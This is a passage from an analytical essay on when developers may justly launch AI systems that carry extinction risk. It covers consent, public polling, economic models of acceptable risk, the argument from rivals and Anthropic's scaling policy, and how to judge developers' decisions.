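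In the two-group example, a two-year wait helps both groups, so delay need not harm anyone. In the real world, though, some people will die in any two-year period, so a developer can't avoid the conflict by waiting.

### Consent, voting and compensation

Häggström accepts that medical consent doesn't extend easily to large projects. He cites Hansson's argument that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. With such a veto, much of the technological progress that has made people richer would have been impossible. But a weaker rule isn't really informed consent, because it leaves some people unable to opt out.

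One response is to ask what people would agree to. Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would consent, and a developer could argue that everyone would accept a launch with a risk below 25% because it would lengthen everyone's expected life. But the doctors can't ask their patient, and they stop treatment if she wakes up and refuses it, while a developer can ask at least some of the people it puts at risk. Hypothetical agreement also depends on assumptions about what people want. The 25% limit assumes that people care only about expected years of life, and a cautious young person would set a lower one. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more generally that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, so it can't bind anyone the way a real one does.

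Häggström would accept democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks a company that proceeds without such elections does everyone an injustice even if nothing goes wrong, because success would still transform work and society.

In the two-group example, people who voted according to their expected years would split exactly in half, so a few extra voters in either group would decide whether the old imposed the gamble on the young or the young denied the old their treatment. A real election would also leave out children, who have the most years to lose. If only Americans voted, the electorate would come from a country with about 4% of the people at risk. A vote would still give a developer more authority than its own calculation does, since voters could debate the decision first and remove those who had misled them.

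Compensation is another way to treat the losers fairly. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would share the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness requires her to get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. Under their Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider compensating people for exposure to a risk as well as for any resulting harm, especially when the harm could kill them and make later compensation impossible.

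Nobody can be compensated after extinction, so the young would have to be compensated before the launch or after it succeeds. At 30% risk, they would each need about 5.7 more years after a success to get back to 60 expected years. If people could transfer years, the old could give up that much of their 20-year gain and still have 17 expected years, compared with 10 if the developer refused to launch. The launch could then benefit everyone. People can't transfer years, but they can transfer money and access to treatment.

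Bostrom and colleagues caution that compensation could discourage useful experiments. If innovators had to pay for every risk they created but couldn't collect the benefits that others received, their incentives might be worse than if they neither paid for the risks nor collected the benefits. Compensation is also no substitute for consent. The girl in Azerbaijan might benefit from the arrangement, but somebody else would have decided for her that the compensation justified the risk.

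### What the public says it would accept

Few surveys ask people to trade a risk of catastrophe against a specific benefit, but the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, did. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In the two-group example, a successful launch also gives people 20 more years, and a plain sum of expected years would allow a 36% risk for it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom, Häggström guesses that most people would refuse a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. The survey gives his guess some support, although only half of the respondents refused, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

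In the same survey, 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. But if we treat the catastrophe as extinction, the 10-year delay is worse for existing people under Bostrom's timing model. The average person would lose about 240 expected years of life, because many people would die before the launch. The survey question, as Noetel describes it, didn't mention deaths from waiting, and respondents might have answered differently if it had.

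Noetel also reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. That is a demanding standard, but respondents may have chosen the safest option because they didn't have to give anything up for it.

American polls on AI are mostly about the speed of development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, in which 55% said slowing down AI development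 would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Asked which was more important for the country, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

People who want to slow AI down may not want to stop it. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that month, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no regulation.

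The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults. 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo, which the survey described as fast, unregulated development. When the institute later announced a call for a ban, it reported a claim by its president, Max Tegmark, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure counts everyone who didn't choose the 5% option, including people who were unsure or who would accept fast development with some regulation. The 64% figure is better evidence of opposition, but it doesn't show how much remaining risk people would count as "safe".

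Many respondents may not have thought about these questions for long. Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues.

People also find this type of risk hard to reason about. In experiments with 2,072 participants, *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) found that people put too few resources into the risks humanity was least likely to survive. Humanity has to survive every danger, so its chances of surviving each one multiply. If it has a 50% chance of surviving one danger and a 90% chance of surviving another, its overall chance is 45%. Adding five percentage points to the lower chance raises the total to 49.5%, while adding them to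 the higher one raises it only to 47.5%. Mistakes like these are a reason to inform voters before asking them to authorise a launch, but they don't entitle the developer to decide instead, since its staff can make mistakes too.

The public doesn't agree on who should decide either. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten favoured managing AI's risks carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

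## How much danger a large gain can justify

Even if people everywhere authorised a developer to decide about a launch for them and agreed to judge it by expected welfare, they could reach opposite verdicts, because they might disagree about how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Gamma measures this. If gamma is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to her welfare. If gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The value of gamma hardly matters for an ordinary pay rise, but it can determine whether enormous wealth is worth a serious risk of extinction.

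### When to stop using a dangerous AI

Under Jones's rule, people should stop using a risky AI once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. That value is about six for an average American today, and it rises as people get richer. Population size doesn't affect the answer, because everyone shares both the growth and the danger.

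With 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, growth divided by risk is 10, so people should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. In Jones's formulas, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c years of consumption if gamma is 1, and 7c − 1 if gamma is 2. The first formula reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. Consumption takes 40 years to grow that much, and the total extinction risk over that time is 33%. The second reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

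American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Someone with a gamma of 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a gain about three times that large, but someone with a gamma of 2 should stop before her consumption doubles.

If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should start running the AI, whatever their gamma. Jones gives a year of life the same value today under every gamma, so gamma affects how long to run the AI but not whether to start. He says he made up the 1% and 2% figures. A developer with a gamma of 1 who couldn't tell these two risks apart wouldn't know whether to run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

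### Why even infinite wealth adds little

When gamma is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With a gamma of 2, the utility of a year of life in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level and death counts as 0. Today's consumption gives a utility of 6, ten times as much gives 6.9, and infinite consumption gives 7. Someone who could either keep today's consumption permanently or gamble on infinite consumption should refuse the gamble if the risk of death is above one in seven, or about 14%.

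In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at launch, and consumption grows by 2% a year if the developer never launches. At his discount rate, this growth would give people half of the possible gain anyway, so the highest acceptable risk falls to about 7%. If a successful launch raised growth to 10% a year instead of making consumption infinite, the limit would be 4.9%.

If gamma is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so any risk short of certain death is acceptable in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists focus on values above 1. That objection seems a fair reason to doubt the lower values, but it relies on a judgement about the gamble that the utility function was supposed to help us assess.

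### Longer lives

A successful launch might also lengthen people's lives. In Jones's second model, 1% of people die each year without such a launch, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If AI halves this death rate, life expectancy doubles to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
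| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a gamma of 2 or 3, longer life matters far more than wealth. Jones discounts each future year by 1% and also by the chance of dying before it arrives. A life expectancy of 100 years is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 discounted years, and one of 200 years is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. If nothing else changed, going from 100 to 200 would make a risk of up to 25% acceptable, because three quarters of 67 is about 50. The ceiling on the utility of consumption doesn't limit this gain, because the gain comes from extra years of life rather than higher consumption in each year.

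The same reasoning applies to a yearly risk. If an AI raises the yearly risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points but lowers the yearly risk of ordinary death by 0.5 points, each person becomes less likely to die in a given year. Jones's planner would approve of the AI even if consumption didn't grow.

Jones also tries a much lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight. With a gamma of 2 and infinite consumption, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on ordinary deaths. If AI halves them, the limit rises from 30% to 91%. Births continue at the same rate in this model, so a lower death rate means more people in every later generation as well as longer lives. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born every year and the planner doesn't discount future welfare. Doubling their lifespan doubles total welfare, so the planner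 should accept a risk of up to 50%.

These high limits assume that the developer can only choose between launching now and never launching. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better while safety work is still reducing the risk.

### Why similar models disagree

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, makes a similar comparison but usually reaches much lower limits. In the April 2026 revision, an AI that takes over the main economic decisions raises growth from 1.75% to as much as 30% a year, unless it kills everyone immediately. With a discount rate of 3% and a gamma of 1, a planner should accept a risk of up to 45%. With a gamma of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is only 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but their table shows that this is a misplaced decimal point.) They conclude that a planner would nearly always avoid such an AI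 unless it was almost completely safe.

This drop comes partly from curvature and partly from where Growiec and Prettner set zero utility. They set it at the bare minimum of consumption needed for survival, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a gamma of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million for each year of life, compared with the $250,000 that Jones uses.

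We can separate the two effects by keeping their growth and discount rates but valuing a year of life at six years of consumption, as Jones does.

| Gamma | Limit in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Limit if a life-year is worth six years of consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Curvature still makes a large difference in the last column, but it no longer rules out nearly all risk. Anyone who cites the 0.28% figure should therefore be willing to defend valuing a year of life at $17 million, which is more than American safety agencies usually pay to save an entire life.

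Discounting also has the strange effect of making certain extinction acceptable if it comes late enough. A planner with a gamma of 1.5 would accept the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover, but 42 years would be enough for a planner with a gamma of 1. At a discount rate of 3%, welfare 42 years from now counts for little more than a quarter as much as welfare today, so this planner would trade a long future for a few decades of very fast growth.

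### Paying to reduce the risk

A society that expects companies to develop AI anyway can still decide how much to spend on making it safer. Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk. If workers accept $1,000 less in pay to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed, the value is $10 million. This doesn't imply that any of them would accept certain death for that amount.

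Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million because American agencies use that figure or a higher one when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In his model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, or if a life is worth $5 million, the optimal share is 8.3%. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the share to 29.5%.

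Jones then runs the model ten million times with different assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. Without counting future generations, the average share is 8.1% of GDP. The share is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much safety a given amount of money would buy.

The baseline recommendation also appears inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, but reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to use a decade's income to calculate what the spending achieves but a single year's income to value a life. If we use annual income for both, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so spending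 nothing would be best. With that correction, the model would still recommend 15.8% of GDP if the initial risk were 10% instead of 1%. The simulations use the same formula, so they probably overstate the case for spending too.

A simpler calculation in the same paper doesn't have this problem. If an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk over the next 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. This figure is an upper limit because it assumes the risk is removed completely, and real safety work would remove only part of it.

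In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley look for specific measures that are worth more than they cost. They start with published estimates of a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or about 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

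At $10 million a life, a programme that reduced this risk by one thousandth would be worth about $100 per American, or more than $30 billion in total. A $10 billion programme with that effect would therefore be worth more than three times its cost. Shulman and Thornley concede that the AI estimate is the most speculative of the three, but a cheap programme may be worth having even if the true risk is several times lower than estimated.

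Shulman and Thornley also want to show that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't count at all. They think an argument based on future generations goes too far, because following it would require extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk. A democratic government couldn't follow it, because most voters care only to a limited extent whether future generations exist. Shulman and Thornley expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as following that argument would. They support extra measures, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, only as far as people today are willing to fund them.

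### From small risks to large ones

People's choices about small risks don't show how they would judge a 30% chance of death. Suppose someone faces a one-off risk of dying and, if she survives, can consume more for the rest of her life. The table uses Jones's two utility formulas to show how much she would need to consume, as a multiple of today's level, for the gamble to be worth taking.

| Risk of death | Gamma of 1 | Gamma of 2 |
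| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.06 times | 1.06 times |
| 10% | 1.95 times | 3 times |
| 14% | 2.7 times | 43 times |
| 30% | 13 times | No amount is enough |

At a 1% risk, the two formulas give almost the same answer. Economists who observed only small risks could therefore estimate the value of a statistical life quite well without being able to tell which formula was right. At a 30% risk, the formulas' answers differ completely, and someone judging the launch in the two-group example would need to know which one to use. Most safety measures reduce risk only slightly, so the evidence for spending on safety is better than the evidence for any particular limit on a launch.

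The risk of extinction also differs from an individual's risk of death, even when the probability is the same. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people don't regard these as equivalent, and that their view could lower the limit on acceptable risk. Fleurbaey's rule also distinguishes them, but it favours the 10% chance of extinction.

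*The Economics of p(doom)* mentions a theory from evolutionary biology that might explain why people fear shared risks more than equal risks to individuals. A family line can survive if a random tenth of its members die young in every generation, but it will almost certainly die out if every generation has a 10% chance of losing all its members at once. Evolution may therefore have made people more cautious about shared risks, though that doesn't show the extra caution is right.

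A more ordinary reason to expect extra caution is that extinction would kill a worker's children as well as the worker. When she accepts a dangerous job, the pay she demands reflects the risk of her own death, which she knows her children would survive. If she also cares about their lives, that pay understates how much she would give up to prevent extinction.

Whoever makes the decision may also be less cautious than most people. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a few leaders of AI companies could decide for everyone, and that these leaders' success in business points to an unusual tolerance for risk. They think a gamma of 1 may partly represent this situation. If so, Growiec and Prettner's 45% limit describes a gamble that such leaders might take, and it doesn't give everyone else a reason to accept that gamble.

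### Which values of gamma the evidence supports

For consumption, Growiec and Prettner concentrate on gamma values of at least 1. They call 1.5 empirically reasonable, citing the economists Raj Chetty, who estimated people's aversion to risk, and Fatih Guvenen, who studied how willing people are to move consumption between years. The usual formula uses one gamma for both, although someone might save readily for old age and still hate gambling. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this limitation and say a more general model would separate the two.

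Even between 1 and 2, the choice of gamma makes a large difference to how much risk is acceptable. In Jones's first model, with a yearly risk of 1% and a gamma of 1.5, people would stop after about eight years, when consumption had a little more than doubled and the total risk had reached 8%. The total risk was 33% with a gamma of 1 and 4% with a gamma of 2. Studies of people with ordinary incomes can't easily narrow this range, because nobody in them has had the chance to consume 55 times as much as before.

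Gamma for years of life is separate from gamma for consumption, and it can't be as high. In Bostrom's formula for life-years, a gamma of 1 or more gives immediate death a utility of minus infinity. A person with that utility function should refuse even the smallest chance of dying now. Jones can use a gamma of 2 for consumption because he adds a constant that sets the utility of death at zero. So it would be a mistake to apply an estimate of gamma from income studies to years of life.

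Bostrom's gamma of 0.26, which he took from health economics, lowers the highest acceptable risk in the two-group example from 36% to 31% under a plain sum. The square-root rule, which corresponds to a gamma of 0.5, gives 24%.

People's survey answers suggest much greater caution. Half the respondents in the Australian survey refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. If one of them had 40 years left, treated the catastrophe as certain death, and cared only about how long she would live, her refusal implies a gamma of at least 0.975. At that value, the limit in the two-group example is below 2%. But she may have refused for her children's sake, or because she didn't believe the offer, and neither reason is evidence of how she values her own later years.

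Jones's results for longer lives are also sensitive to this choice, because his model discounts future years but otherwise values them all equally. In his model, halving the death rate could justify a 25% risk on its own. Applying a gamma of 0.26 to his discounted years lowers that risk to about 19%, and a gamma of 0.975 lowers it to below 1%.

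## Judging the developer rather than the outcome

If everyone agreed on a utility function, including how quickly extra wealth and extra years of life lose value, they could rank the possible results of a launch. To judge whether the developer had acted well, they would also need to know what would have happened if it had held back and how it reached its decision.

### The argument from rivals

In the two-group example, nobody launches if the developer doesn't. Real developers often argue that a rival would launch a more dangerous system, and that a careful developer therefore lowers the total risk by launching first.

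To see what this argument requires, suppose the developer's system has a 45% chance of killing everyone. Launching it gives people an average of 0.55 × 55 = 30.25 years, fewer than the 35 they have if nobody launches. But if the developer refuses, a rival may launch a system with a 60% risk, which would leave people with an average of 22 years. If the rival would do so with probability q, refusing gives people an average of 35 − 13q years, so launching is better when q is above about 37%. If the rival's system had a 50% risk, q would have to be above about 63%. If the two systems were equally dangerous, launching would never be better.

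The argument also requires the developer's launch to stop the rival's. If the rival goes ahead anyway and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system kills everyone is 78%. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to explain how a successful launch would prevent later, more dangerous ones.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on a version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how it handles catastrophic risks. In an earlier edition, the company promised to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. It drops that promise in the current edition, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and careful ones could no longer do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

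Anthropic promises that if it ever justifies a decision partly by the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway, it will publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how that comparison affected the decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic could then call the industry's risk unacceptably high and still proceed. A company with a clear lead can't make this argument, and Anthropic says that if it had such a lead, it would delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had the lead.

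A lead can be hard to measure. Saunders warns developers not to "race your own shadow" by assuming, without checking, that a competitor is close. He adds that a competitor may have come close by copying the leader's technology, and so might not overtake a leader that stopped. In that case, an estimate of q based on the two companies' equal test scores would be too high.

### When every developer makes the same argument

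Suppose two developers each have a system with a 45% risk, and each believes the other's system has a 60% risk. Each therefore concludes that it should launch if the other is at least 37% likely to launch. One of them launches, and people's average falls from 35 years to 30.25. Each developer reasoned correctly from its beliefs, but they could not both be right that the other's system was more dangerous.

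A judge who assessed each developer separately, taking the other's conduct as fixed, would have to weigh each company's beliefs and might excuse both. Assessing them together would mean comparing what they did with what both could have done, and the judge would find that the average person had lost almost five years as a result of their choices. Sharma and Monalisa describe the same problem in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*: each company can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

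Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, makes a related objection to the writer Scott Alexander, who wants to keep open a plan in which safety-minded companies build superintelligence first and use their lead to make it safer. Vitalik says this amounts to the same thing as a call for American dominance in AI, since in both plans the good side accelerates before the bad side can catch up. Developers may still differ in how dangerous they are, but reckless companies can use the argument as sincerely as careful ones, so a judge needs evidence of that difference that doesn't come from the developer's opinion of itself.

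The verdict also depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose a company's system has a 50% risk today, the risk falls by a tenth each year, and without competition the company would launch in six years, at a risk of about 27%. A newcomer then enters the market. Its systems are always a fifth less risky than the company's, but the competition brings the launch forward to two years from now. The newcomer launches first, at a risk of about 32%. The company's system would have had a risk of about 41% that day, so the newcomer can truthfully say that it made the launch safer. But if the comparison starts before the newcomer was founded, the newcomer raised the risk at launch from about 27% to about 32%.

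According to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, former Anthropic researcher Shaya Zarkesh thinks the company's belief that only it will take the right precautions has accelerated the race and made cooperation harder. This is one former employee's judgment, and nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic. But haste could raise the risk in clear ways. Bostrom and colleagues expect racing developers to invest less in safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and avoid control methods that make a system perform worse.

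### Finding out whether rivals would stop

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both would rather pause together than race together. Some OpenAI staff have called for coordination to slow the race. Many American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

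Holden Karnofsky, who helped write Anthropic's current policy, doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma fits today's industry. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A prisoner's dilemma played only once predicts the same behaviour, so he really seems to disagree with people who hope rivals would match a company's restraint. He also thinks a company in the lead can propose a joint pause more credibly than one that has fallen behind.

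Alexander argues against the view that companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He thinks this would weaken the safety-minded companies that people would need if a global pause never came. Zvi replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to.

A company could also pause for a limited time. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that it stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody follows. Such a pause would provide evidence about q, which people who make the argument from rivals otherwise have to assume. The company would lose little if its lead were longer than the pause. Irving thinks this may be easier than promising to pause if others do, because the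 company would have to use ambiguous evidence about its rivals to decide whether to act on that promise.

Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. In November 2026, without waiting for them, it postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Six weeks is probably too short to show whether competitors would follow, especially since Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. Still, a developer that has tried a pause, or seriously tried to negotiate one, can more credibly say that its rivals left it no choice.

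### What the developer gains and what the world loses

A company may also use the argument from rivals because it wants to launch anyway. Suppose a successful launch brings the world a benefit of 100, of which the developer gets 10, while a catastrophe does 1,000 of harm, of which the developer bears 10. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the developer's expected gain is 10(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 50%. The world's expected gain is 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is positive only when p is below 100/1,100, or about 9%. At a risk of 30%, the developer has an expected gain of 4 and the world has an expected loss of 230.

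Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, calls such risks an externality and compares AI developers with fossil fuel companies, which profit while everyone suffers from climate change. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer's leaders would die too if humanity went extinct. But they also stand to gain far more from success than most people do, so they may accept a risk that is bad for the average person.

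Competition can remove even the 50% limit. Suppose a rival will launch an equally risky system if the developer refuses. The developer loses 5 if the rival succeeds and 10 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Refusing is then worth −5(1 − p) − 10p to the developer, and launching is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p. Launching is better for the developer unless catastrophe is certain.

Developers and governments may misjudge their own interests, however. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper that Leonard Dung co-wrote, argues that the self-interested case for racing rests on underestimating the risks, overestimating the private benefits and neglecting the alternatives. Correcting those mistakes would make racing less attractive, but a developer with the payoffs in the first example could understand its interests perfectly and still accept five times as much risk as the world should.

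One remedy is to make the developer bear more of the loss. It receives a tenth of the world's gains. If it bore a tenth of the losses too, its own loss would rise from 10 to 100 and its limit would fall to 9%. A court can order compensation after an ordinary accident, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody can sue after extinction. A government could instead charge the developer 90 × p before the launch. At a risk of 30%, the charge would be 27, turning the developer's expected gain of 4 into an expected loss of 23. The government would need its own estimate of p, since the developer would have a financial reason to report a low one.

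Private incentives can also prevent good launches. If a perfectly safe system cost 15 to build, the developer would lose 5 by building it, although the world would gain 85. Someone who judged developers only by how much risk they took would miss this failure.

### Honest mistakes

A developer that cared only about the world's welfare could still be too eager to launch. One reason is the optimiser's curse, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described and named in 2006. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose value they have overestimated, even if their estimates are right on average.

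Suppose a developer compares ten launch plans, each really worth the same as not launching, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 units. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 15 units more than not launching. With a hundred such plans, the average rises to about 25. A safety score can be inflated in the same way when a company trains several versions of a system and releases the one that scores best.

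The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average value of such plans. Suppose launch plans are worth −10 on average, and their true values have a standard deviation of 5. With the same errors as before, the developer should give its own estimate a weight of one fifth and the average a weight of four fifths. If it estimates a plan at +20, the corrected estimate is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4, so it should refuse. This correction is hard to apply to superintelligence because nobody has a record of past launches from which to calculate the average.

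When more developers can each act alone, it is more likely that at least one will launch by mistake. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a launch would be harmful, and each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one launches is about 67%. To bring that down to 20%, each developer would have to cut its chance of error to about 4%.

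If a launch required three of the five to approve, the chance of a wrong approval would fall to about 6%. Requiring all five to agree would make that chance almost zero, but any one of them could then block a good launch by mistake. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good launch, at least one would do so 67% of the time. A majority vote therefore works better than unanimity in this example, unless a harmful launch is so much worse than a missed benefit that almost any delay is worth accepting.

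The calculation assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and use similar tests are more likely to be wrong together, which lowers the chance that at least one makes a mistake but also makes a vote less useful. They may also tend to err in the same direction. Bengio argues that when the risks are so uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution. Once one developer has wrongly decided to launch, the others can use the argument from rivals to justify launching first.

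### Lucky successes

People tend to judge a reckless decision more kindly when it turns out well. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this problem moral luck in the 1970s. If two people drive home equally drunk and equally badly, and only one of them hits a child, most people blame that driver more.

A successful launch is only weak evidence that the developer was careful. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a developer took a 1% risk or a 30% risk. After a success, the probability that it took the larger risk falls only from 50% to about 41%. If the developer takes the same risk five times and succeeds every time, the probability falls to 15%. Records from before the launch, such as test results, staff objections and near misses, may be much stronger evidence.

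Luck also matters when a developer justifies a dangerous project by pointing to a rival. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project partly because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Germany was not close. It would be unfair to blame them for not knowing this at the start, though Saunders thinks they might have found out sooner. He admires the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who resigned once it was clear that Germany wouldn't get the bomb. Anyone who uses a rival as a justification has a duty to keep checking that the rival is still close.

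### Calculation, rules and outside review

A developer could estimate the expected welfare of each launch or follow a fixed rule. The table compares these approaches using the earlier payoffs of 100 and −1,000 for the world and a system that is equally likely to have a 2%, 8% or 30% chance of catastrophe. It shows when each approach permits a launch, assuming that everyone knows the risk.

| Catastrophe probability | Value to the world of launching | Maximise the world's expected welfare | Launch only below 5% | Maximise the developer's own gain |
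| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 78 | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 8% | 12 | Launch | Refuse | Launch |
| 30% | −230 | Refuse | Refuse | Launch |
| Average value to the world | | 30 | 26 | −47 |

The 5% rule discards useful information, so it forbids a launch at 8% that would benefit the world. On average, it yields 4 units less than an ideal calculation would, while letting the developer follow its own interests yields 77 less. A rule could look worse with different numbers, particularly if it blocked many valuable launches, but it doesn't have to be very precise to improve on a calculation that omits most of the harm.

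Karnofsky gives the practical case against rigid rules. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that, once its models reached a certain level of capability, the company would have to protect them against government-backed attackers. He saw no way to do this in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years, and he thought that slowing down alone would be a mistake. He also worried that the policy put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because staff would constantly have to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough.

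That pressure exists because the company wants to continue. Removing the rule may make the assessments more honest, but it also removes what would make the company stop after an alarming one. Karnofsky's own evidence shows that rules can work. He credits the policy with getting teams across Anthropic to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. He concludes that rules work best when they set ambitious but achievable targets.

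Readers who replied to Karnofsky doubted that the old policy had ever been a rule. One argued that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever its leaders no longer think a pause is a good idea. Another complained that few people had mentioned how much money the company's leaders stood to make. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had written about escape clauses for when competitors didn't follow such policies.

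A rule also needs someone other than the developer to measure the risk. If a self-interested developer could report any number it liked, it would claim a risk below 5% in all three cases, and the average result would again be −47. Suppose outside reviewers catch a false claim with probability c and stop the launch when they do. The rule is then better than a ban on all launches only if c is above about 64%. In this example, good reviewers matter much more than whether the limit is 5% or 9%.

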